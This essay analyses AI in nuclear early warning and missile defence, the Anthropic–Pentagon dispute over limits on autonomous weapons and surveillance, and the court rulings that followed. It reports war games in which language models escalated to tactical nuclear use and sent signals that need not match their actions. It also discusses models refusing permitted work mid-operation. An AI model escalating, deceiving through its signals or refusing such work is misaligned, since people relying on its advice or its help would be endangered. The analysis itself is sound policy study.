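Every step from the first satellite detection to the NORAD commander's judgment informs the president's decision, as does the work of the officers who then present the possible responses. The 2022 wording therefore requires a human in the loop for any of these steps that is critical.

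Read literally, the Pentagon's statement of February 2026 would allow software to do all the work leading up to the president's decision. A program could classify the launch, report an attack with 97 per cent confidence and rank three responses, and no one would have to review its work before the president saw it. As long as the president chose, a human would have decided whether to use nuclear weapons.

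That may be more than the official meant. He told a newspaper that the policy "remains" in place, so he may have been shortening the older wording. But a contract or directive based on his shorter version would permit things that the older wording forbids.

The long version is also unclear, because nobody has publicly defined "critical". It can hardly require a person to look at every infrared image, since warning satellites have always detected launches automatically. A reasonable reading is that a person must judge whether the evidence amounts to an attack before a warning reaches the president. It is less clear what should happen to detections that software dismisses. If a program dismisses a real launch as sunlight on clouds, the president won't hear of an attack, which may matter as much as a false warning. But officers could not review every dismissed detection without losing most of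 the benefit of the software.

The 2024 law leaves more room for AI in early warning. Congress saw opportunities for AI to strengthen the "security" of early warning networks, which could mean only protecting them from hackers. The advocacy group Encode, which helped develop the provision, reads it more broadly. Its *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* describes a policy that allows AI in early warning while humans keep the final authorization. On that reading, the law lets the Pentagon decide how to use AI in the steps before authorization.

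### Why an interceptor falls outside the rule

These commitments all concern nuclear weapons. The ground-based interceptors and those planned for orbit are non-nuclear, so firing one does not use a nuclear weapon or carry out an order to use one. The limits on automating interception come from the Pentagon's policy on conventional autonomous weapons and from the law of armed conflict.

The American commitments would, however, require a human decision before the United States fired an interceptor with a nuclear warhead, because that is a use of nuclear weapons even if the only target is an incoming missile. Safeguard's interceptors had nuclear warheads in the 1970s, and Russia's interceptors around Moscow are generally believed to have them too. The Senate committee's ban would also apply, since it covers any launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon, with no exception for defence.

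One could argue that the rule should cover some non-nuclear interceptors, because its purpose is to stop a machine from starting a nuclear war. An orbital interceptor that fired by itself at a Chinese rocket might start one. This is a good argument for a new rule, but the existing ones shouldn't be read that broadly. The closest the Biden–Xi statement comes to such a rule is a separate sentence in which the two leaders stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". That could apply to interceptors, but it doesn't forbid anything.

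The word "informing" applies indirectly to part of a missile defence. Suppose one program combines the sensor data for both the interceptor crews and NORAD. Under the 2022 wording, the program could send its tracks straight to an automated interceptor, but a person would have to assess them before they went to the president as evidence of an attack. Engineers could build the system that way, but they would have to plan for it from the start, because a single automated display for everyone would be cheaper and simpler.

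### How interception affects retaliation

Launch under attack means firing nuclear missiles after warning of an enemy attack but before the enemy's warheads land, so that land-based missiles can be used before they are destroyed in their silos. In the 2022 review, the U.S. Department of Defense said the United States keeps this capability but does not rely on it, because its forces are meant to survive a first attack. The department also expected the president to have time for full deliberation in the most plausible scenarios.

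A president considering launch under attack would want to know whether the interceptors had worked. In the earlier example, the ICBM lands after 35 minutes. The crew has a good track at minute 10 and can fire until minute 24, and each interceptor takes about ten minutes to arrive. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a launch order takes five minutes to carry out and the retaliatory missiles need another two to get clear of their silos. The president would then have to decide by minute 28.

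The first interceptor could report a result at minute 20, in time to help. One fired after minute 18 would arrive too late, which rules out the last six of the crew's 14 minutes. Commanders might therefore want to fire early so the president would have an answer, even though waiting would give the sensors longer to find the real warhead.

The answer could also be wrong. In the earlier example of four shots at one object, the object was a decoy 20 per cent of the time. Sensors would detect a flash and fragments whether the interceptors hit a warhead or a solid decoy, so one in five reports of a hit would be about a decoy, and the warhead would still be in flight. The president might hear that a city was safe, and the warhead could destroy it several minutes later.

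A report of failure would have the opposite effect. If the president learned at minute 20 that every shot had missed, he would have eight minutes to decide whether to retaliate before the warhead landed. He would gain little by hurrying if only one missile was coming, because nearly all of the American arsenal would survive it. In an attack by hundreds of missiles, he would have much more reason to consider an early launch, but 44 interceptors could not change the outcome, so their results would hardly matter. The two decisions would affect each other most in an attack of intermediate size, or after the United States had built a much larger defence.

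A good defence could make an early launch less tempting, since a president who expected it to protect the silos could wait. But if Chinese leaders feared that an American first strike would destroy most of their missiles and that Golden Dome would stop the rest, they would have more reason to launch on warning. They would then be relying on their own sensors and software, which the United States knows much less about than its own.

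### Russia's Perimeter system

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand in the West, to make sure it could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. The system went on duty in 1985. The best-known account is in David Hoffman's 2009 book *The Dead Hand*, which draws on interviews with Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on the system.

According to that account, leaders would switch Perimeter on during a crisis. The system then monitored Soviet territory for signs of nuclear explosions, such as shaking ground, flashes of light and radiation, and tested its links to the military's General Staff. If it detected explosions and the links had failed, authority to launch passed to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could fire command rockets, which would fly over the country and radio launch orders to the surviving missiles.

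Hoffman reports that Soviet designers also considered a fully automatic version, but that the Soviet Union did not build it. Other accounts describe Perimeter as able to launch without anyone's approval, and no outsider has been able to inspect it. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it was still in service. Russia has not disclosed how much of it is automatic today, whether it stays on in peacetime, or whether it uses modern AI.

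If Hoffman's account is right, Perimeter has a human in the loop and would satisfy the Pentagon's short formula. But it fits the 2022 formula badly, because the officers in the bunker would have lost contact with everyone else, and almost everything they knew about the attack would come from the machine.

Yarynich defended Perimeter by arguing that leaders who trusted it to retaliate after their deaths would not have to launch on a warning that might be false. The argument has some force, but it depends on the system not triggering a launch when there has been no attack, and nobody outside Russia can judge how reliably it would avoid that.

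### Advice before the decision

AI can shape most of a decision on nuclear use even if a president makes the final choice. Paul Dean of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear dangers, told the Washington Post that having a human in the loop was not enough. In comments reprinted by The Philadelphia Inquirer, he asked "to what extent will AI impact that human decision-making?"

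Suppose a president has six minutes to decide and a program offers three responses. It leaves out waiting because the officers who configured it asked for military responses. The president may never think of waiting, and nothing in the record would show that software had influenced the choice. Marking one response as "recommended" would have a similar effect, especially on a president who had never practised disagreeing with the program.

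Dean was commenting on war games run by Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London and published the results in February 2026. Payne had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two nuclear-armed countries in invented crises. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted what its opponent would do, and chose a public signal and an action. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and a model's signal did not have to match its action.

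The models played 21 games. In about 95 per cent of them, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model surrendered or made a concession, though they sometimes reduced the level of violence. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games with no fixed end but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline.

The Post's summary, that the models "all quickly favored launching warheads", makes this sound more like a preference for all-out war than it was. The games are also weak evidence about the advice a real president would get. The models were playing leaders in a contest, with no real population to lose, and might answer differently if asked to advise a human. They chose from a list with many nuclear options, and they may have imitated the crisis fiction and strategy books in their training data. The results do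 not show how far human players would have gone with the same list. All three models are now old, and a government would probably use one it had adapted and tested for the job.

The effect of deadlines is still worth studying because a missile attack always has one. If a model gives cautious advice when it has plenty of time but aggressive advice when the prompt mentions a six-minute deadline, officers who tested it only in slow exercises would misjudge how it behaves. A better experiment would give human teams the same simulated attack with and without a model's advice, vary the time limit, and measure how often the advice changed their decisions.

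## Does allowing AI interception weaken limits on lethal autonomy and surveillance?

Allowing AI to help shoot down missiles need not weaken either limit, as long as the permission specifies what the weapon may hit. A general permission for "missile defence" would weaken the limit on autonomous weapons, because the phrase can be read to cover anything from a warhead in space to the soldiers who launched it. It would affect the limit on surveillance less directly, through sensors and software that can track people as well as missiles.

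### Why Anthropic set the two limits

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", which he defined as weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involvement. He supported partly autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine, and thought fully autonomous ones might one day prove critical to American defence. He added that Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon make them more reliable, but that the Pentagon had not accepted.

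Opinio Juris' *(Ir-)Responsible by Design* (2026) describes the limit on autonomous weapons as a technical one rather than a rejection of autonomy. This is mostly right, but Amodei also wrote that such weapons cannot exercise the judgment of trained troops and need safeguards that don't exist yet. A more accurate model would not by itself provide those safeguards.

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, shares the doubt about reliability. He once ran Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage and drew protests from Google employees over their company's involvement. *Former General sees Pentagon painting ‘bullseye’ on Anthropic* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that he called Anthropic's limits reasonable and said language models were not ready for national security work, least of all in fully autonomous weapons.

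The surveillance limit has a different basis from the weapons limit. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) calls mass domestic surveillance a violation of fundamental rights. Emails described by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also raise a technical concern, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, but Anthropic's main objection applies even when surveillance works as planned. The case for the surveillance limit therefore gets stronger as models improve, while the case for the weapons limit gets weaker.

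The missile scenario tests only the weapons limit directly, since nobody needs an American's browsing history to hit a missile.

### What a missile tracker shares with a surveillance program

Missile-warning software and software for monitoring people both combine data from different sources, track many targets at once and flag whatever looks unusual.

Surveillance programs match data from different sources to work out whether a phone and a web browser belong to the same person, much as a missile warning centre works out whether a hot spot in a satellite image and a radar echo come from the same rocket. Data brokers often sell phone locations under a code number instead of a name, but the addresses where a phone spends every night and every weekday soon reveal who owns it. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye et al., 2013) examined 15 months of phone records for 1.5 million people and found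 that four points in time and space were enough to single out 95 per cent of them.

The program can follow each phone by predicting where it will be next and matching new records to the closest prediction, as a missile tracker does with radar echoes. People's movements are harder to predict than those of a warhead coasting under gravity, but their habits make them partly predictable.

Flagging unusual people has the same problem as missile warning, because real threats are so rare that even an accurate system produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 1,000 of 260 million American adults are planning an attack, and a program flags 99 per cent of them and only 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 990 plotters and about 260,000 innocent people, so a flagged person would have about a 0.4 per cent chance of being a plotter. A false alarm about a rocket usually ends within the hour, but an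 innocent person could stay on a list for years without knowing it.

Claude is poorly suited to finding a warhead among decoy balloons but well suited to compiling a file on a citizen, because a language model helps most with combining records. It can read posts, court filings and messages, and match two spellings of a name to the same person, which used to take an analyst's time.

Missile warning and surveillance share methods but are not equivalent. Missile warning uses heat and radar measurements, while surveillance uses records of what people do, say and buy. An ICBM's track lies over foreign territory or in space, and following it doesn't infringe anyone's rights, so NORAD needs no warrant.

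These differences are smaller for cruise missiles, because a defence against them has to watch the air over American cities. In 2014 the Washington Post reported that the Army planned to fly two tethered airships over Maryland, with radars that could detect cruise missiles and track vehicles on the ground. In a test in Utah, their maker had fitted one with a camera and used it to watch people pretend to plant a roadside bomb. The Army said it had no plans to use such cameras in Maryland, but a permission for missile defence that did not mention cameras would have left that choice to the Army.

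The government's legal authority to watch Americans is disputed. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal". In his reply to the Pentagon's demand, Amodei pointed out that the government can legally buy detailed records about Americans without a warrant. Both statements can be true if Parnell does not count purchased data as surveillance.

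Michael told Pirate Wires that surveillance was not the Pentagon's business because "we're not the FBI". But the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) and the National Security Agency (NSA) are both part of the Pentagon. The DIA told Senator Ron Wyden in 2021 that it bought phone location data and did not think it needed a warrant to use it. The NSA has acknowledged buying some internet records about Americans. Michael also complained that Anthropic itself gathers data from the internet on a huge scale. That raises real privacy questions, but Anthropic cannot arrest people or use military force against them.

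### The argument behind the scenario

Michael never set out his argument formally, but it seems to run like this:

1. Shooting down a missile aimed at an American city is plainly right.
2. Nobody could approve the shot in time, so the weapon must be autonomous.
3. Anthropic's limit forbids the use of Claude in autonomous weapons.
4. The limit therefore forbids something plainly right.
5. Anthropic should therefore drop the limit and accept all lawful uses.

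Almost everyone would accept the first step as Michael described it. But his description leaves out the chance that the warning is false and where an intact warhead might land. Given those risks, shooting may still be right, but it is no longer clearly right in every case.

The second step holds for an interceptor in orbit that has to strike while the missile's engines burn, but not for the existing ground-based interceptors, whose crews have minutes to decide. The step also doesn't show that the weapon needs Claude instead of a trained classifier.

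The third step depends on the wording. The usage policy quoted by the court barred "lethal autonomous warfare", and an interceptor that destroys an uncrewed missile kills no one if it works as intended. Amodei's definition covers weapons that remove people from the loop entirely, so it might not cover an interceptor that an officer can still call off. Anthropic could have argued that its limit never applied to missile defence. An explicit exception was still sensible, because a crew should not have to interpret the word "lethal" while a missile is in flight.

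The last step of the argument doesn't follow. Ambulances sometimes have to drive through red lights, but that only justifies exempting ambulances, not abolishing the lights. If the problem is stopping missiles, an exception for missile interception solves it, and Anthropic says it offered one.

Michael's complaint that he could not foresee every exception is a better argument, but the missile scenario hardly supports it, because he had foreseen that scenario. The argument concerns emergencies that nobody has thought of, and no one can give an example of those in advance.

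The exception also has to fit the reason for the limit. A model considered too unreliable for other weapons may still be justified in missile defence, where the most is at stake, if people cannot act in time. The defender would otherwise have no defence, so even a mediocre automated weapon may help. By contrast, a drone that cannot tell a rifle from a shovel can usually wait for a person to look. The exception therefore makes sense when people are too slow and a mistaken shot does little harm. An orbital interceptor meets the first condition, but it meets the second only when no rival is likely to mistake the shot for an attack.

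Michael may hold a similar view. SecurityWeek reports that the military is developing procedures for different levels of autonomy depending on the risk. Such rules would also treat some autonomous weapons as acceptable and others as too dangerous.

### The ticking bomb

Philosophers have argued for decades about a similar hypothetical, in which the police have caught a terrorist who has hidden a bomb in a city. The bomb will soon explode, he won't say where it is, and torturing him would make him talk. People who think torture would be justified here often conclude that the law should allow it in some cases.

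In his 1978 article *Torture*, the philosopher Henry Shue admitted that he could not deny that torture was permissible in a case exactly like this one. He still thought the law should ban it, and suggested that artificial cases make bad ethics, as hard cases are said to make bad law. His *Torture in Dreamland* (2006) explains more fully that the story gives interrogators things they seldom have in reality, such as certainty that they hold the right man and that he will tell the truth in time. The story also leaves out what a government would need to torture effectively, including trained torturers and an institution that employs them between emergencies.

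The legal philosopher David Luban made a related objection in *Liberalism, Torture, and the Ticking Bomb* (2005). He argued that the ticking-bomb story is about one decision, but a government that permits torture is choosing a practice, with its own training and habits. Fritz Allhoff, who defends torture in rare cases in *Terrorism, Ticking Time-Bombs, and Torture* (2012), thinks such hypotheticals help test whether a moral ban is absolute.

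Both sides of that debate would help intercept the missile. Allhoff is right that the scenario is a good objection to the claim that autonomous weapons are always wrong. But Anthropic did not hold that view, and Amodei had accepted that such weapons might prove critical.

Shue's method shows that the scenario adds a true warning, an interceptor that works and a target that cannot be anything else. It leaves out the thousands of armed satellites that would stay in orbit for years between attacks, passing over other countries' rockets. Anyone deciding whether to build the system has to judge those years as well as the 90 seconds.

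The comparison is partly unfair to Michael, because torture deliberately harms a helpless person even when it succeeds, whereas a successful interception may harm no one. Automatic missile defences also exist and have saved lives. A person can therefore completely reject the ticking-bomb argument and still support an automated interceptor. But both arguments go from one extreme case to a general permission.

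Israel tried an exception for interrogation. In 1987 an official commission led by Moshe Landau, a former Supreme Court president, approved "moderate" physical pressure on suspects, partly because of ticking-bomb reasoning. By the late 1990s, the human rights group B'Tselem estimated that the security service was torturing about 850 Palestinians a year. Few of them can have known about a bomb about to explode. In 1999 the Supreme Court ruled that the service had no authority to use these methods, though an interrogator who faced charges could still plead necessity.

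That solution keeps the ban and lets a person who breaks it in a real emergency justify doing so in court. It would not work for an orbital interceptor, because engineers have to build and test the weapon years before anyone needs it, so they need permission in advance. That is a good reason to write a carefully worded exception for missile defence into a contract.

### Six cases

Four distinctions help show how broad such an exception should be: whether the target is an object or a person, whether the weapon defends or attacks, whether it guards a fixed area or searches freely, and how long someone has to intervene. The times below are illustrative.

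| Case | Object or person | Defence or attack | Area | Time for a person to intervene | Covered by "missile defence"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBM warhead coasting in space | Object | Defence | One tracked path | About 14 minutes | Yes |
| Cruise missile among airliners | Object, with people in similar objects nearby | Defence | Fixed, but shared with civilians | Up to about three minutes | Yes |
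| Drone swarm over a base | Objects | Defence | Fixed | Under a second for each drone | Unclear |
| Base-defence laser | Whatever the operators allow | Defence | Fixed, within a few kilometres | Seconds, and the beam can stop at once | Depends on the target |
| Strike on a mobile launcher before it fires | Object with a crew | Attack, perhaps in self-defence | Open search | Minutes to hours | Unclear |
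| Hunt for the launcher's crew | People | Attack | Open search | Hours to days | No, on an ordinary reading |

The ICBM warhead is the easiest case and also the one where a person has enough time to approve the shot, so automation is useful but not essential.

Missile defence can kill people even when it aims only at objects. A cruise missile and an airliner both fly at about 250 metres a second, so the software has to tell them apart by altitude, route, identification signals and radar shape. A ground radar can first detect a missile flying at an altitude of 50 metres when it is roughly 45 kilometres away, which leaves three minutes before it reaches the radar. Mistaking an airliner for a missile could kill hundreds of passengers, but an exception based only on the intended target would apply the same rules to this case as to the warhead in space.

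Speed is a strong reason to automate the response to the drone swarm. If 200 drones arrive over 100 seconds, a person would have half a second to approve each shot. But a drone that returns to its base isn't a missile in the ordinary sense. The drafts that Anthropic's spokesman described to Albergotti also covered "similar uses", which would probably include shooting down drones. But "similar" sets no clear limit, so the phrase could cover many other things too.

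Michael's example of a laser that protects sleeping soldiers specifies a weapon rather than a target. Few people would object to the laser shooting at drones, but it could also be aimed at a truck approaching the gate, or at the driver. An exception for the laser could cover all three targets, while an exception for uncrewed aircraft would leave the truck and its driver protected from automatic fire.

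The term "missile defence" is most ambiguous when the target is a launcher. Destroying a missile on the ground is the surest way to stop it, and President Trump asked for ways to defeat missiles before launch in his January 2025 order for what became Golden Dome. A Pentagon lawyer could reasonably describe a strike on a truck-mounted launcher in China as missile defence, but the strike would still kill the crew and might start the war it was meant to prevent.

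Experience also suggests that software would make many mistakes. During the 1991 Gulf War, aircrews reported destroying about 80 of Iraq's mobile missile launchers. The Air Force's later survey could not confirm any of them, and concluded that most of the targets had been decoys, tanker trucks or other objects that looked similar.

Speed is a weaker reason for autonomy here, because the search may last for hours and a person can examine an image before the strike. The Pentagon has a different reason for autonomy if a drone loses its radio link, because no one could then approve the strike. An exception that Anthropic granted because people are too slow would not cover that situation.

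Any exception for missile defence should not cover hunting the crew, though someone could argue that the hunt prevents the next launch. The hunt would also combine surveillance with the use of weapons. Software would look for the soldiers through their phones, faces, families and routines, using the same methods as a program that tracks Americans. Anthropic's surveillance limit would not apply, because the soldiers are foreign and the company supports lawful foreign intelligence. Its weapons limit would apply only if the software also fired without a person's approval.

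If an officer approved each name on a list compiled by Claude, neither limit would clearly forbid the strike. In Scientific American's *How Anthropic’s safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon*, Peter Asaro, who campaigns for limits on military robots, compares this with Lavender and Gospel, Israeli systems that reportedly used AI to produce long lists of targets for human approval. +972 Magazine reported in 2024 that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name from Lavender. The Israeli military disputed the report and said analysts checked every target independently. An officer with several days to find a missile crew could check much more carefully, but the limits, as Anthropic describes them, include no standard for how careful the check must be.

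A narrower exception could allow automatic fire only at a munition that carries nobody and is already flying toward the place the weapon defends, and only if a supervisor has a real chance to call off the interception. That would cover the warhead and most drone swarms, including when the laser is used against them. It would cover the cruise missile only if the supervisor had good enough information to protect the airliners, and it would exclude the launcher and its crew.

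It would also exclude the shot Michael described, which has to be fired before anyone knows where the rocket is heading. An exception that covers boost-phase interceptors has to permit automatic fire at rockets that might not be missiles. Anthropic and the Pentagon could agree to allow "missile defence" and still disagree about the case that started their argument.

### An emergency that nobody foresaw

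The Pentagon's worry is strongest for emergencies that no one anticipated. On September 11, 2001, the American rules for hijackings were based on the assumption that hijackers would want to land and that officials would have time to consult one another. The 9/11 Commission found these rules unsuited in every respect to what happened. Vice President Dick Cheney relayed authorization to shoot down hijacked airliners within minutes of hearing that one was approaching Washington. He and the president could change the rules that quickly because they were the government's own. If a supplier's contract had prohibited the change, officials would have had to ask the supplier for permission or break the contract.

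The same morning also shows the danger of a fast response. By the time Cheney gave the authorisation, the last hijacked plane had crashed. Soon afterwards he authorised fighters to engage another aircraft reported a few miles away, which turned out to be a medical helicopter. An automated defence with new instructions to attack suspicious aircraft might have shot it down.

Michael has also warned that a model could "just stop in the middle of an operation" if an operator violated its terms, according to iTnews' *AI contract restrictions could threaten military missions, US official says*. A federal appeals court ruled on September 25 that the Pentagon could reasonably worry about deaths if Claude refused to cooperate during active operations, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The evidence included Claude's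 refusal to answer researchers' questions at one government agency.

That was probably the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the commercial version of Claude, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The military's version records risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic cannot see the scores. The monitoring system also cannot interrupt the model, so a breach of the contract would not shut the model off.

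Even if an "all lawful uses" clause replaced the contractual limit, a model might still refuse because of its training. The clause would change what users may ask without changing how the model behaves. In March 2026, Senator Warner's office (2026) asked AI companies that had accepted the Pentagon's standard whether their models had been trained or tested for lethal autonomous warfare without human oversight. Anyone planning to rely on such a model in an emergency would need the same information.

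The worry is more convincing when it concerns preparation. Building a model into a command system can take years, and engineers will avoid software if they can't tell which future uses its supplier will accept. The Pentagon might then face an unforeseen emergency without a tool that everyone would have wanted it to have. A clear exception would remove this problem for missiles but not for threats nobody has imagined.

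### How an exception can spread

There is also good evidence for the opposing worry, that a permission granted for a narrow purpose can expand. After the September 11 attacks, Congress allowed investigators to obtain business records relevant to terrorism cases. From 2006, a secret court accepted that nearly every American's phone records could be relevant, and the NSA collected them in bulk. In 2014 the government's privacy board reported that it had found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015.

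Limits can weaken even when everyone acts in good faith. *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), by the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, describes how one decision can make the next one cheaper. A city may install street cameras for a modest purpose and refuse to record the footage. Once it has paid for the cameras, recording costs little more, and a proposal that voters would have rejected at the start becomes attractive.

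Missile-defence software could spread in the same way. The Pentagon would pay to connect sensors, test the model and obtain security approvals for interception. Using the system to find launchers would then cost much less than building a separate system, and using it to find their crews would cost even less. Each new use would also be similar enough to the last to seem like a small change.

Limiting the exception to defence would be a weak barrier, because a military that doesn't distinguish defence from attack could still use the software for both. The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026) reports emails in which Michael told Amodei that the military recognised no distinction between defensive and offensive weapons. He has a point, because a radar or a missile can serve both purposes.

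An exception to limits on autonomous weapons doesn't always lead to broader ones. The US Navy has let the Phalanx gun fire automatically for more than four decades, and this has not led to general approval for machines that seek out and attack people, partly because the gun has a short range. A general-purpose model has no such physical limit, and an officer could switch it from analysing missile tracks to searching phone records without Anthropic knowing. That is a good reason to use specialised software for interception, even for tasks that Claude could do well enough.

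## Who should set the limits: the supplier, the Pentagon or Congress?

Congress is best placed to set the outer limits on military AI, because only a law binds both the Pentagon and every supplier. It has passed few such laws so far, so contracts and the Pentagon's own policy set most of the limits. In September 2026, suppliers lost much of their power to insist on limits when a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic.

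### Two kinds of contract

Anthropic wanted a contract that lists forbidden uses and exceptions to them, such as missile defence, while the Pentagon wanted one that permits any lawful use. The choice between them would make no difference for most work, or for intercepting a missile once that exception was in the text. It would matter when an unforeseen use fell into a forbidden category. The Pentagon would then have to wait for Anthropic's consent under the first contract, but could go ahead under the second unless a law or its own policy prevented it.

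Michael had these cases in mind when he said he could not foresee twenty years of needs. A senior Pentagon official similarly complained to Albergotti, "You can't lead tactical ops by exception." But few AI contracts last twenty years. Anthropic's agreement of July 2025 ran for two years and was worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. With two-year contracts, the two sides would renegotiate about ten times in twenty years. Michael's complaint is stronger for a model built into a weapon, because replacing the model could take longer than the contract lasts.

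Anthropic answered that its limits were narrow and, as far as it knew, had not affected any government mission. Amodei said they concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making", according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* (2026). The court record mostly supports him. Anthropic's terms for the military already allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, and the company gave up most of its remaining restrictions during the talks. The Pentagon had also granted the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, while both limits were in force.

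This is good evidence about the work Claude was doing by early 2026, but weaker evidence about an orbital interceptor, which nobody had built and which the limits might have affected.

The two sides could instead have agreed to let the Pentagon depart from a limit in unforeseen cases while an attack is under way, and explain itself to the supplier within a day or two. Under such a clause, officers would not need to phone the supplier while a missile was climbing. The supplier would have to trust the Pentagon to judge what counts as an emergency, but it could refuse to renew the contract if officers abused the clause.

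### What the other suppliers accepted

In *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*, Ma (2026) reports that Michael said he wanted to give every AI company "the same exact terms" because he needed more than one supplier. Hegseth had already ordered, in a January 9 memorandum, that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow "any lawful use".

OpenAI published part of its agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February. The agreement lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. This restriction hardly limits their use in an interceptor, because the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each shot.

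As further safeguards, OpenAI said that its models would run only in the cloud, with its own safety software and security-cleared staff involved, and that the agreement locked in the Pentagon's policies as they stood at signing. Running only in the cloud would keep the models out of a kill vehicle's onboard computer, but they could still be used in a command centre on the ground, where Golden Dome's software may decide to fire. Within days OpenAI added wording against the deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through purchased data.

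Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in a memo to his staff, though he was describing a rival that had just taken his company's place. Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior robotics engineer at OpenAI, had less reason to be unfair. She resigned over the agreement, saying that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization were lines that "deserved more deliberation than they got".

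Less is known about xAI and Google. The Pentagon official told Albergotti in February that xAI's model, Grok, was "already on board" for classified work. Google was still in talks in March, and press reports in April said it had accepted a similar standard. Neither company has published its contract, so outsiders can't check whether the terms are the same.

A supplier's limit constrains the Pentagon less when other suppliers don't impose it. Until early 2026, Claude was the only AI model authorised for classified work, and officers could not easily replace it. Michael told All-In that he realised this after American forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January, when Anthropic asked Palantir, a defence software company, whether Claude had been used. He wondered what would happen if "some refusal happened for the next fight". Now that the Pentagon has several suppliers, a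 limit that only one of them insists on will mostly determine who gets the contract.

### Could a supplier's limit delay an interception?

A supplier can write a limit into the contract, train the model to refuse, or require the customer to call for permission. These methods would have very different effects during an attack.

A contract clause can't stop a program from running, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic cannot shut down a model that the military has deployed. If a crew used Claude in a way the contract forbids, the interceptor would still launch and the legal dispute would follow. The clause has its effect years earlier, when engineers decide whether to build the system around Claude.

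A contractual duty to ask permission before firing could delay the shot if the crew obeyed it. A five-minute call would use more than a third of the 14 minutes available in the earlier midcourse example, and it would rule out any shot in the boost phase. But no mechanism would hold the interceptor back during the call, so an officer could fire without asking, which would break the contract but might save a city. Testing can't solve this problem, but writing an exception into the contract in advance can, because the crew would then not need to ask.

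A trained refusal is the most serious of these limits, since it could delay the shot even if everyone at Anthropic wanted the interceptor to launch. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) gives it a lot of weight. Anthropic trains Claude not to help make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and to follow a written "constitution" of principles, including ones about privacy and avoiding harm. A model trained this way might mistake a request about a nuclear warhead for a forbidden one. In the boost phase, a single refusal could use up all the time available to fire. A midcourse crew could switch to another program if the designers had supplied one.

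Testing can settle much of this beforehand. Military testers and cloud companies try out each new version of Claude on prompts that imitate real tasks, and the deployed version does not change afterwards. A simple rule shows how much they could learn. If a model never refuses in a series of tests, then with 95 per cent confidence:

highest likely refusal rate ≈ 3 / number of tests

If Claude handled 3,000 simulated attacks without refusing, testers could be fairly sure that its true refusal rate was below one in 1,000, but only if real attacks resembled the simulated ones. Testers can't simulate an emergency that nobody has imagined. Engineers could guard against an unexpected refusal by having a conventional program take over whenever Claude fails to answer within a second. That program would also take over if the computer crashed, which is at least as likely as Claude refusing on moral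 grounds.

Changing suppliers would not remove the problem, because OpenAI, Google and xAI also train their models to refuse some requests.

### From the ultimatum to the courts

On February 24, 2026, Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and gave him until 5 p.m. on Friday, February 27, to let the Pentagon use it for any lawful purpose. Hegseth said that if Amodei refused, the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, which would keep it out of defence work. It might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president compel companies to supply what the country's defence needs. It is hard to see how the Pentagon could justify both threats, since the first implied that Claude was too risky to use and the second that the Pentagon could not do without it.

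Amodei refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. On March 3 Hegseth signed designations under two statutes. Anthropic received the notices on March 4, the same day Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft: "I think we are very close here."

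Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts because Congress requires challenges under one of the statutes to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | The same, or extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
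| Who ruled | Judge Rita Lin, Northern District of California | Three judges of the D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Designation struck down on August 27 | Designation upheld 2–1 on September 25 |

Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it publicly, given the company no chance to respond beforehand, and misapplied the statute. She also ruled against the wider bans of February 27. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum by Michael, which warned that Anthropic could disable Claude mid-operation. The government later dropped that claim. Lin also pointed out that officials had kept working with the company they called a threat. By April, according to news reports she cited, the Pentagon's NSA had begun using Anthropic's newer model, Mythos. She stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

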